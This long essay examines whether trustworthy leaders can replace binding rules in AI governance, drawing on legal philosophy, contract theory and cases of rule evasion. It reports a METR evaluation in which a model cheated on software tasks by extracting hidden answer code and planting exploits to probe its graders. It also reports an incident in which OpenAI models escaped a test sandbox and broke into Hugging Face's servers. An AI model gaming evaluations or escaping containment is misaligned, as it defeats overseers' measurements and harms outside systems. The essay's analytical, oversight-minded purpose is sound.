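# Character and Rules in the Governance of AI: Whether Good People Can Replace Formal Limits, and Why Formal Limits Fail Under Pressure

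## What is being compared: rules, discretion and character

AI governance is how people decide which AI systems to build, when to release them and who may use them. For the most capable systems, a small number of people make those decisions: the founders and chief executives of a few companies, the directors and trustees above them, and the officials who regulate the companies or buy from them. People have long disagreed about how to keep those in such positions from doing harm. Some rely on formal rules such as statutes, charters and published policies, while others think rules fail too easily under pressure and care more about who holds the job.

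Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. That day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added, in remarks that NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Suppose that Amodei means it and is as careful and honest as his admirers believe. What would a binding rule add? And what could a rule do about the head of another AI company who is neither careful nor honest?

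A rule adds durability even when a good person is in charge. Luise Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, points out that a responsible chief executive can leave, a cautious founder can change their mind, and nobody bases food safety on an executive's personal feelings about salmonella. Her short opinion post offers no evidence, but it states the case for rules clearly. A rule also gives an honest executive something to cite when an investor asks for an earlier launch. When a bad person is in charge, a rule does very little unless someone else notices the breach and has the power to act on it.

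### The terms

A formal rule is a written statement, in a law, charter, contract or company policy, of what someone must or must not do. Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves to whoever applies it. If a company's policy forbids releasing a model before safety testing is complete, someone still has to decide which tests count and when they are complete.

Character here means a person's lasting disposition to act on certain values, even against their own interests. An executive who delays a product when the delay does them no harm has shown almost no evidence of it. An outside enforcer is a person or body that can make an organisation keep a rule and does not stand to gain from a breach. Many candidates meet only half of that definition. A company's own safety staff may want the rule kept but lack the power to insist, while its large shareholders may have the power but stand to profit from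 the breach.

### Who decides what

Chief executives make the decisions closest to the technology. *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, a Reuters profile of Amodei in The Straits Times, describes several such decisions at Anthropic. The company paused training of a next-generation flagship model for more than a month over security concerns. It delayed the release of its Mythos models because of hacking risks, which by Amodei's account probably used up much of a lead of several months. It also rejected the US military's contract terms, after which the government blacklisted its technology. The profile attributes these choices to the company and does not establish who argued for what, but a former employee told Reuters that Amodei is ultimately responsible for strategy.

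Directors can replace the chief executive, so the power to choose directors is more basic. Shareholders usually hold that power, but at OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the directors, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees can elect and remove those directors but have no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive themselves.

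Investors can sell their shares, and they can vote if those shares carry votes. Staff usually have no formal say, but a company cannot train a model without them, so they can refuse work, resign or speak out. They also have a financial interest in the company. NPR estimated the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and a long safety delay could reduce that. Officials can write the law, take companies to court and, as customers, choose whose products the government uses.

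### The layers of rule

Five kinds of commitment bind these people, and they differ mostly in who can undo them.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature | Public officials through the courts; sometimes private parties |
| Corporate charter | Directors and voting shareholders | Shareholders, through the courts |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Either party, through the courts |
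| Safety framework | The company that wrote it | The company itself, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | Nobody directly; an official may sue if the pledge misled the public |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose duties to the public are set partly by statute and partly by its own charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. The Delaware Code's chapter on *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but it need not make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

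The duty is weaker than it sounds because only shareholders can enforce it. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people whom the public purpose would benefit. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a suit far easier to bring. Two per cent of a company worth about $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, but at the opening price of $111.50 a group of shareholders needs only about 18,000 shares between them to reach $2 million. Shareholders are still poor outside enforcers, because they may lose money when the company puts safety first.

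Such a suit is hard to win, because a director's decision satisfies the law if the director is informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A Delaware court applied that test in July 2026 to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, analyses the case. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of its board accepted a rescue that could lift two lenders' stake from roughly 25% to roughly 85%. The lenders' debt would convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021.

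At an ordinary company, the court would have asked whether the directors' process was reasonably designed to get the best available price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that he could not apply that standard because directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh two other interests as well as price. He dismissed the suit but left open whether an adapted form of close scrutiny might apply. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better deal, not its attention to the other two interests.

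That dispute was about money, but the same protection covers any decision that involves the balance, so it would presumably also protect a board that a shareholder accused of neglecting safety. The form therefore gives directors legal permission to put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel them. It is a formal rule that mainly widens discretion, and how directors use that discretion depends on them and on whoever appointed them. The commitment is also easier to leave than it used to be. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority shareholder vote to give up public benefit status, though a company can set a higher threshold in its own charter.

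Contracts bind more tightly, because each side has a motive to hold the other to the terms. But they protect the public only incidentally, since outsiders usually cannot enforce them and the parties can renegotiate whenever both want to.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical one commits the company to test its models for severe risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, and to tighten security or restrict release as the risks grow. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt such policies, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve had published one.

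A company can rewrite its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. Readers who want to know what Anthropic has bound itself to therefore need to check the date of the version they are reading. The number of versions doesn't prove backsliding, since a policy about a fast-changing technology has to change with it.

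Public pledges have the least legal force. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and a late-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published no framework. But a pledge can acquire some legal force indirectly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that its poorly secured testing is a public nuisance and violates the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up profits from those practices (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After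 the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has yet tested these allegations. Still, Bonta comes close to the definition of an outside enforcer because he gains nothing from lax testing at OpenAI, though as an elected politician he presumably has ambitions of his own. But the deception claim is based on the gap between a company's words and its conduct, and a company can close that gap by promising less.

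### Laws, examples and two kinds of trust

The classic statement of the case for rules is Article XXX of the Massachusetts constitution, which John Adams drafted in 1779. It bars the legislature, the executive and the courts from exercising one another's powers, "to the end it may be a government of laws and not of men" (*Declaration of the Rights of the Inhabitants of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts*, 50 Constitutions). Adams had used the phrase in an earlier newspaper essay and credited it to the English writer James Harrington. In notes for a 1772 speech, quoted by the history site Don't Know Much, he wrote more bluntly that a free government should "trust no man living with power to endanger the public liberty."

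Under the article, men still do all the governing, but the clause divides them so that those who make a rule do not also judge their own compliance with it. This is more modest than the claim people often read into the slogan, that laws can govern without people.

Confucius held nearly the opposite. In the *Analects* he teaches that subjects governed by regulations and punishments evade them and feel no shame, while subjects led by virtue and ritual correct themselves. He compares the effect of a ruler's goodness on the people to wind bending grass.

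In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains why large societies lean towards Adams's view. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and on technologies that constrain behaviour. You can ask a friend to carry a package across town because you know the friend, or you can hand it to the post office, whose staff you have never met. Both work for one package, but only the post office's approach can grow into a global delivery network. Schneier thinks people constantly confuse the two kinds of trust, especially with companies, when they mistake the spokesperson for the organisation. By that reasoning, a listener who trusts Anthropic because of Amodei's promise has drawn a conclusion about a corporation from a judgement of one man.

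He grants that social trust has drawbacks. Systems that work at scale have to ignore most context, which makes them less flexible and builds in bias. These drawbacks may be greater for AI than for his examples. Airlines and restaurants do similar things millions of times, so regulators have had many failures to learn from, but decisions about releasing an unusually capable model have few precedents. His argument about scale also applies less to a board than to the public. Hundreds of millions of users cannot know a chief executive's character, but seven directors who work with that person for years might, so interpersonal trust could be a reasonable basis for the board's decisions even if it is a poor one for the public's.

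### Three claims about character

Arguments about good people and good rules tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that character can replace rules. Anthropic's share prospectus comes close to this when it calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which The Straits Times quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Yet even there the company wrote the founders' power into a formal rule, a share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. To support the claim, someone would have to show that outsiders can identify trustworthy leaders in advance, that such leaders hold firm when doing so requires sacrifice, and that their successors do too. One admirable founder cannot establish that. Better evidence would come from comparing organisations under similar pressure, some with binding rules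 and some without.

The claim that rules need people of good character to work is much weaker than the claim that such people can replace rules, and Adams could have accepted it. Evidence for it would come from a case in which the rule stays the same and the person changes. If conduct changes too, the person mattered. But if conduct changes only where the rule was vague, better drafting might have achieved the same result as a better person.

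Finally, character may serve as a reserve if rules fail, as when an official refuses an unlawful order or an engineer reports what managers have hidden. The evidence for this is biased because people remember the refusals that worked. A fair count would include those who objected and lost their jobs while the project went ahead, and those who saw the problem and kept quiet. It would also record whether the objectors had any power when it was needed, since conscience may offer little protection if the board can dismiss the person that afternoon.

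## Why a written rule needs someone to interpret it

The claim that rules need good people to work starts from the fact that rules are written in general words so that they can cover many cases. A particular case may have features that the rule's author never considered, so someone has to decide whether the rule covers it. A second rule about how to interpret the first does not help much, because it is also written in general words. No rule can state all the conditions for applying it, so at some point a person has to make a judgement.

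The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly keeps out cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic cannot settle those cases, because deduction can begin only once somebody has decided whether roller skates, for example, count as a vehicle. Hart concluded that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". New inventions keep adding to the penumbra, and much of the language of AI policy already falls within it. For instance, somebody had to judge which safeguards were adequate in order to apply Anthropic's former promise to pause without them.

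*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Hart as answering the American legal realists, who he thought underestimated how often the law is clear because they had studied too many hard appeal cases. Most drivers never wonder whether they may drive across the grass, and their decisions never reach a court. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, had already admitted that the cases he studied were unrepresentative, writing that litigated cases have the same relation to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania has to normal life.

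Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in a case that looks easy, without asking what the rule is for. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule against vehicles in the park kept it out. As Schauer reads him, the purpose that matters is the one a reasonable person would see in the law, which may differ from what its drafters had in mind.

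If Fuller is right, interpreters have more power than Hart allowed. They can appeal to a rule's purpose to avoid a silly result, but also to excuse a breach. If a company forbids releasing a model before testing is complete, its chief executive could argue that the purpose of testing is safety, that this model is obviously safe, and that the last three weeks of tests are therefore unnecessary.

Some of this freedom may come from choice rather than from the nature of words. Hart later called the feature "open texture", and Brian Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) that readers have misunderstood the phrase. Bix reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves them discretion. A society could instead apply its rules more mechanically and accept a few absurd results, such as a park without its memorial.

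### The physician who comes back early

The complaint about general rules goes back at least to Plato's *Statesman*. In Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation, the main speaker, a visitor to Athens, compares law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has thought of something better. He also compares a lawmaker to a trainer who sets the same exercises for a whole class because he cannot plan for each body in it. Lawmakers likewise have to write general rules, because nobody could sit beside every citizen for life and say what to do at each moment.

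The visitor then describes a physician who leaves written instructions for his patients before a long journey. He comes home early and finds that the weather has changed and another treatment would now be better. It would be ridiculous for him to insist on his old notes. The visitor argues that, by the same reasoning, a ruler who truly understood ruling should be free to override the laws.

Taken alone, that is a case for letting experts govern as they see fit. But the visitor then asks what cities should do when they have no such ruler. He imagines citizens who think that doctors and sea captains have cheated them. They write down rules for medicine and navigation by majority vote, choose officials by lot to apply them, and prosecute anyone who looks into either subject beyond what the rules say. His companion agrees that this would ruin every art. Yet they also agree that it would be worse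 if an official who knew nothing about medicine ignored the written rules for gain or as a favour to a friend. The second-best course is therefore to forbid all violations. Cities have to settle for it because no king appears among them who is as obviously fit to rule as the ruler of a beehive.

The visitor also calls a ruler a tyrant if he claims the expert's freedom to break the law but acts from desire and ignorance. The tyrant and the expert give the same justification, that they must do whatever is best. Plato's argument for discretion therefore helps only people who can tell the two apart, and he reports that most people doubt such an expert could ever exist.

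In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the interpreter the narrower job of correcting the law where it doesn't fit a case. A legislator has to speak generally, so he lays down what is right for most cases, knowing that it will be wrong for some. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human action and doesn't blame the law or the lawgiver. A judge who meets an exception should decide as the lawgiver would have if he had been present. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that masons used in the Lesbian style of building, which bent to follow the outline of each stone.

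Aristotle's judge asks what whoever wrote the rule would have wanted, rather than what would be best, as Plato's physician does. Other people can at least argue with the judge about that question. Aristotle adds that an equitable man does not insist on his rights when doing so would harm others, and takes less than his due even when the law is on his side. This gives outsiders a rough test. If a company's leaders find exceptions to their own policy that always favour the company, they are not practising equity in Aristotle's sense, however clever their readings are.

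### Who decides when the contract doesn't say

In the 1980s and 1990s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart (not the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart) and John Moore developed the main theory of incomplete contracts. People who sign a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen, and what they do foresee may be too expensive to write down or too vague for a court to verify. Every long contract is therefore incomplete, and the theory is about who gets to decide the matters it leaves open. Economists call this power the residual right of control, and it usually comes with ownership. The owner of a machine, for example, may use it in any way that no contract or law forbids.

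The right to decide what a contract leaves open matters even before anything unforeseen happens. Suppose a small software firm could spend $6 million adapting its product to one data centre, which would create $10 million of value. Its contract with the data centre does not mention the upgrade. If the centre's owner can refuse to run it, the two sides will have to bargain after the firm has spent its money. An even split would give the firm $5 million, $1 million less than it spent, so it would not make the upgrade. If the contract were the same but the firm controlled the data centre, the firm could keep the whole $10 million and would go ahead.

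Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions to contract theory (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The long and the short of contracts*, 2016). Per Strömberg, who chaired the prize committee, said the field had influenced subjects from corporate governance to constitutional law (quoted in Vaitilingam, *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics*, 2016).

This applies fairly directly to AI companies. A company's safety framework might cover help with weapons and large cyberattacks. If a new model turns out to be dangerous in some third way, no clause applies, and whoever controls the release decides. Anyone reading such a policy should check who that person is as carefully as they check the list of dangers. As in the software example, a safety team presumably has less reason to spend months gathering evidence about an unfamiliar risk if the chief executive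 can overrule it on everything the framework leaves open.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Lawmakers can choose how much to leave for courts to decide. With a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, drivers know in advance what they must do. Under a law against driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow (1992) defined the difference by timing. Officials give a rule its content before people act, and a standard its content afterwards. He stresses again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) that the level of detail is a separate matter, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

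Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the question comes up. In an invented example, regulators might spend $100,000 on research to write a good rule and $1,000 to apply it to each case, while a standard might cost $10,000 to draft and another $10,000 in expert argument for each case.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
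| 3 | $103,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $1,010,000 |

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard after the tenth case. But rules prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. If the rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten, and each mistake does $50,000 of damage, the rule costs an average of $5,000 more per case and takes 23 cases to become cheaper than a standard that makes no mistakes. If the rule is wrong in one case out of five, it never becomes cheaper.

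Releases of unusually capable AI models are rare, and each model differs from the last, so a standard looks better in this comparison of administrative costs. But the comparison assumes that whoever applies the standard is competent and has no stake in the answer. A company that has already spent a billion dollars on a model is likely to interpret "reasonably safe" generously. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of fixed rules, which is that whoever writes one has to choose the number before knowing whose product it will delay.

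### A 40-hour threshold

An evaluation from June 2026 suggests that a numerical limit settles little when people disagree about the measurement, even if they all agree that 41 is more than 40. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

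METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it. The estimate therefore depended on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

A hypothetical law requires an outside review before the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The time-horizon estimates are METR's.

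| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the invented law apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, the standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A better-drafted law would name a scoring method, and the standard one would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the limit. But someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating, and the evaluators believe that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Someone would also have to decide whether to use the best estimate or the top of the interval. Under the standard method the interval ends at 40 hours, so if the top counts, a law worded "above 40 hours" and one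 worded "40 hours or more" would give opposite results.

The standard method also marks cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly gets a lower score and more easily escapes review. A legislature worried about losing control of AI systems would be unlikely to want that, and Fuller would have told the judge to consider what the law was for. But counting every exploit as a success is no better, since the resulting figure of 270 hours is well beyond the range where the tasks give reliable results.

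METR instead based its own conclusion on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That may well be right, but METR reached this conclusion through expert judgement rather than by applying a formula.

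It also matters who the experts answered to. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under the invented law, a company with that power could keep the 71-hour figure from the regulator if the figure depended on private data.

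### Narrowing the choice

Written rules still settle many cases. If every way of scoring a model put it between two and six hours, the 40-hour law would clearly not apply, and no one would need to argue about cheating. A numerical trigger creates a large core of clear cases, in Hart's sense, and most disputes are about cases at the edge of that core.

Past decisions leave an interpreter less room to choose. Once a regulator has ruled that it discards attempts in which a model cheated, it has to explain itself if it counts them as failures for the next company. Publishing the reasons for a decision also helps, because others can then challenge them. METR published all three estimates and explained how it arrived at each. If it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which its standard method would have justified, few readers would have known that there was a choice to dispute.

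The remaining device is an independent judge, which John Adams considered at length. The preamble to the Massachusetts constitution, in the text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, makes it the people's duty to provide for "an impartial interpretation, and a faithful execution" of the laws. In a 1776 essay, quoted on the state's history page *John Adams & the Massachusetts Constitution*, Adams wanted judges to be learned, patient and of "exemplary morals". To keep them so, he wanted them to hold office for life during good behaviour, receive salaries fixed by law, and not depend on "any man, or body of men". Judges in the colonies served at the pleasure of the Crown, and in 1773 he had argued that they were "far from independent".

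Article XXIX of the Massachusetts constitution, which FindLaw reproduces, promises citizens judges who are "as free, impartial and independent as the lot of humanity will admit". The last words limit the promise to what is humanly possible. Most people who interpret an AI company's safety framework fall far short of even that standard, because the chief executive whose plans they review can usually dismiss them.

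Each device also leaves some discretion. Someone has to judge which earlier decision the new case resembles, and an official can make up his mind first and write the reasons afterwards. An independent interpreter has one less motive to misread a rule but may still read it badly. Outside auditors might supply some of the independence that company staff lack, provided the company cannot choose or silence them.

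### Whether good interpreters are enough

Adams is better known for a sentence that seems to point the other way. "Our Constitution was made only for a moral and religious People," he wrote as president in October 1798, in a letter to officers of the state militia (*From John Adams to Massachusetts Militia*). Otherwise, he wrote, avarice and ambition would break its strongest cords "as a Whale goes through a Net". He was replying courteously to an address from the officers and gave no evidence for the claim. He was also writing about the whole population, arguing that the government had no power strong enough to control a people without restraint. He did not suggest that a few virtuous leaders could do without rules, and he wanted judges' salaries fixed by law.

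The American judge Learned Hand (1944) went further in *The Spirit of Liberty*, a speech for I Am an American Day, warning against resting too much hope on constitutions, laws and courts. He said that liberty lies in people's hearts, that no court can do much to help it when it dies there, and that while it lives there it "needs no constitution, no law, no court to save it."

The second of those claims does not follow from the first. A country may need decent citizens to keep its liberty, but it can have them and still lose it if a few people who are not decent get hold of the army or the treasury. Hand saw part of this danger. In the same speech he said that where men recognise no check on their freedom, freedom soon belongs only to "a savage few". He also described the spirit of liberty as one that is "not too sure that it is right", which would give an executive who shared it good reason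 to want somebody else to check the decision.

The argument from interpretation therefore proves that rules need interpreters and gives good grounds for wanting them to be honest, but it does not establish who they should be. A founder could interpret the rules, but so could a regulator or a court, and a founder has more to gain from a convenient reading. The argument also does not show that a good interpreter is enough. An honest reading of a weak rule gives a weak result, and a correct reading of a strong rule achieves little if the interpreter has no power to stop a release.

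The need for interpretation explains only some of the failures of written rules. Many broken commitments were clear to the people who broke them. For example, a park keeper who lets a rich donor drive a car across the grass knows that the rule against vehicles forbids it.

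## How rules give way when keeping them becomes costly

The donor who wants to drive across the park has four ways to get past the rule. He can persuade the town council to add an exception for donors, or find a lawyer to argue that the council didn't mean to ban a slow car carrying a benefactor. He can rely on the keeper not to enforce the rule. If the keeper does enforce it, he can get the council to replace him with someone who will let the car through. Only the first way changes the sign at the gate, so after any of the others, a visitor who reads the sign will think the rule still holds.

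Rules for governments and companies erode by the same four routes, and people often combine them.

| Route | Who acts | What outsiders can see | What would block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment | Whoever has the power to change the text | The new wording, if they compare it with the old | A veto for someone who gains nothing from the change, or a supermajority vote |
| Reinterpretation | Whoever applies the rule, often with a lawyer's help | The decision, though not always the reasons | An independent judge, and a duty to publish reasons |
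| Non-enforcement | The enforcer, by doing nothing | Usually nothing, unless an insider reports it | Outside inspection, protection for people who report, and a second enforcer |
| Replacement of the enforcers | Whoever appoints and dismisses them | The change of personnel, but rarely the motive | Fixed terms, and appointment by outsiders |

The easiest way around a rule depends on the kind of rule. An AI company that dislikes a statute must persuade a legislature to amend it, so it may instead hope for a lenient regulator. The same company can quickly rewrite its own safety framework, so it has little reason to break it in secret. If it amends the framework whenever a clause is about to delay a release, it can truthfully say it has never violated the framework.

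### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidential term limits are a good test of how people get around a rule, because the rule is clear and everyone knows when it applies. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

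None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it and 44% involved some other method, and the shares overlap because some presidents tried more than one. Several asked a court to rule that the limit didn't apply. Others had a new constitution drafted and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, put a loyal successor in office, or delayed the election by citing instability.

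A two-term limit leaves almost no borderline cases (what H. L. A. Hart called a rule's penumbra), yet presidents who asked their courts to remove it failed only once. Evo Morales of Bolivia filled the highest court with sympathetic judges who were willing to reinterpret the limit. Courts helped in 30% of the cases in which a president stayed in office past the limit. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, in Colombia, that had stopped an attempt. Niger's constitutional court tried to stop another but failed.

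Amending the constitution was riskier, and 40% of attempts failed. The public resisted in most of the failed cases, and protesters in Paraguay and Burkina Faso set fire to the legislature. Opponents have more warning of an amendment than of a court ruling, because they can organise against a known text and date.

These success rates make it hard to believe that clear wording and a constitutional court are enough to protect a rule. They don't show that reinterpretation would work for anyone who tried it. A president presumably goes to court when he already expects the judges to agree, and one who expects riots may never propose an amendment.

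Two-thirds of the presidents who tried to keep control through a loyal successor failed. Vladimir Putin famously succeeded by putting Dmitry Medvedev in the Russian presidency for a term while keeping control himself. A founder who chooses an heir to protect a company's values has a different aim but faces the same difficulty, because the heir will have the power and may have different ideas.

No president in the figures openly ignored the limit, probably because a president who stays past the date cannot hide it. Versteeg and colleagues cite an earlier count of nine leaders who ignored their limits outright between 1870 and 1993. Few people outside a company would know if someone there skipped a safety test, so companies are likely to leave rules quietly unenforced much more often.

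### When breaking a rule pays

A simple model helps to explain when people start looking for a way round a rule. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a person keeps a rule as long as

b < pL + r

where b is the gain from breaking it, p the chance of being caught, L the loss if caught, and r the person's own unwillingness to break it. All but p are in the same units. One way to think of r is as the smallest gain for which the person would break the rule if nobody could ever find out.

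If the chance of being caught is p = 0.5, the loss if caught is L = 16, and the person's reluctance to break the rule is r = 3, the expected loss is 8, and adding the reluctance gives 11. The person would therefore keep the rule when breaking it gains 10, but not when it gains 100. With the same p and L, only a person whose r exceeded 92 would keep the rule at a gain of 100.

| What changes | b | p | L | r | pL + r | Result |
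| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0.5 | 16 | 3 | 11 | Keeps the rule |
| Profit raises the gain | 100 | 0.5 | 16 | 3 | 11 | Breaks it |
| Fear silences reports | 10 | 0.14 | 16 | 3 | 5.2 | Breaks it |
| Ambition supplies a justification | 10 | 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 9 | Breaks it |
| Detection becomes certain, but the gain is large | 100 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 | Breaks it |
| The penalty rises with the gain | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 103 | Keeps the rule |

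The more profit a company could make by breaking a rule, the greater the temptation to break it. A young company may sincerely adopt a strict rule when breaking it would bring in very little. If the company becomes a hundred times more valuable, the same people face a much larger temptation to break the same rule, even if none of them has become greedier. This is one reason to be careful with promises that founders made before they had anything to lose by keeping them.

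Fear lowers p because detection usually depends on somebody speaking up. Say that three employees know about a breach and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If a manager frightens them until each has only a 5% chance of reporting, that chance falls to about 0.14. The written rule and the official penalty are unchanged, but a gain of 10 is now enough to make breaking the rule worthwhile. Real employees watch one another, so once one has lost a job for speaking up, the others may well all stay quiet.

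Ambitious people who think their work is vital can tell themselves that a rule was never meant to stop something so important, so they needn't feel that they are breaking it. Lon Fuller's method of reading rules by their purpose gives them a respectable way to make this argument. Profit, fear and ambition all played some part in the scandals at Enron, Wells Fargo and Boeing.

In the model, the four routes change the terms on the right-hand side. Once someone amends a rule, or a court narrows it, to allow the conduct, L drops to zero. An enforcer who stops looking brings p close to zero, and an obliging new enforcer can reduce both p and L. In the starting case, the person would not break the rule for a gain of 10. But if the conduct became lawful and they still felt a reluctance of 3 about it, they would gain a net 7, so they would be willing to give up to 7 to get the rule changed. The presidents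 who amended their constitutions instead of ignoring them may have reasoned similarly.

The model assumes that the person who gains from breaking a rule also bears the penalty, but a company may pay a fine years after the executive responsible has left with the bonus. It also assumes that lawmakers can raise L without limit. An individual can lose little beyond a job, a fortune and their liberty, while the gain from being first with a very capable AI system has no obvious ceiling. At p = 0.5 and r = 3, L would have to exceed 194 for a person to keep the rule when breaking it would gain them 100.

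### The person with no price

Some people would not break certain rules for any gain. They don't make the comparison at all, so their r is not just a very large number. Most parents think this way about selling a child, but it is less clear how many people do when deciding when to release a product.

Outsiders cannot easily identify people who would keep a rule no matter how much they could gain by breaking it. In the example, where the expected loss is 8, a person whose r is 50 behaves just as they do until the gain reaches 58. Few executives ever face a temptation that large, and those who do may face it only once, so a long record of honesty about small gains is weak evidence of how someone would act when the gain is very large.

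A person who cannot be bribed may still be persuaded by an argument. A chief executive who would never skip a safety test to get rich might skip one to stop a reckless competitor from reaching a dangerous technology first. Here b is the catastrophe they think they are preventing, and it can be as large as they imagine. Sincere concern for humanity does not protect against this temptation and could make it worse. A willingness to let somebody else check the argument would help.

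Someone who refuses to break a rule can protect it only while they keep their job. People who stand to gain from a breach can try to remove anyone who refuses, and most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their own seats within weeks. Even an incorruptible person can protect a rule reliably only if they are hard to dismiss, which usually requires another rule.

### Parchment barriers

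The model takes p and L as given, but writing a rule down does not establish either. James Madison (1788) made this complaint about the American state constitutions in *The Federalist 48*, while arguing for the proposed federal one. Most of the states had defined the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts, then relied on "parchment barriers" to keep each within its limits. Madison thought experience had shown that this protection was greatly overrated.

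His first example was Virginia, whose constitution declared that the three branches should be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, wrote that all three powers had nevertheless ended up with the legislature. It made no difference to him that the legislators were many and elected, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one." The judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their living, and some of them needed its support to stay in office, so they were unlikely to object. If they did, the legislature could bind them by passing its decision as an act.

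Pennsylvania had gone further and set up a council of censors to find out whether anyone had violated its constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had done so repeatedly. Legislators had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, violated the right to trial by jury, and taken over powers that belonged to the executive. They had also changed judges' salaries from time to time, although the constitution required them to be fixed, a rule John Adams had relied on to keep judges independent.

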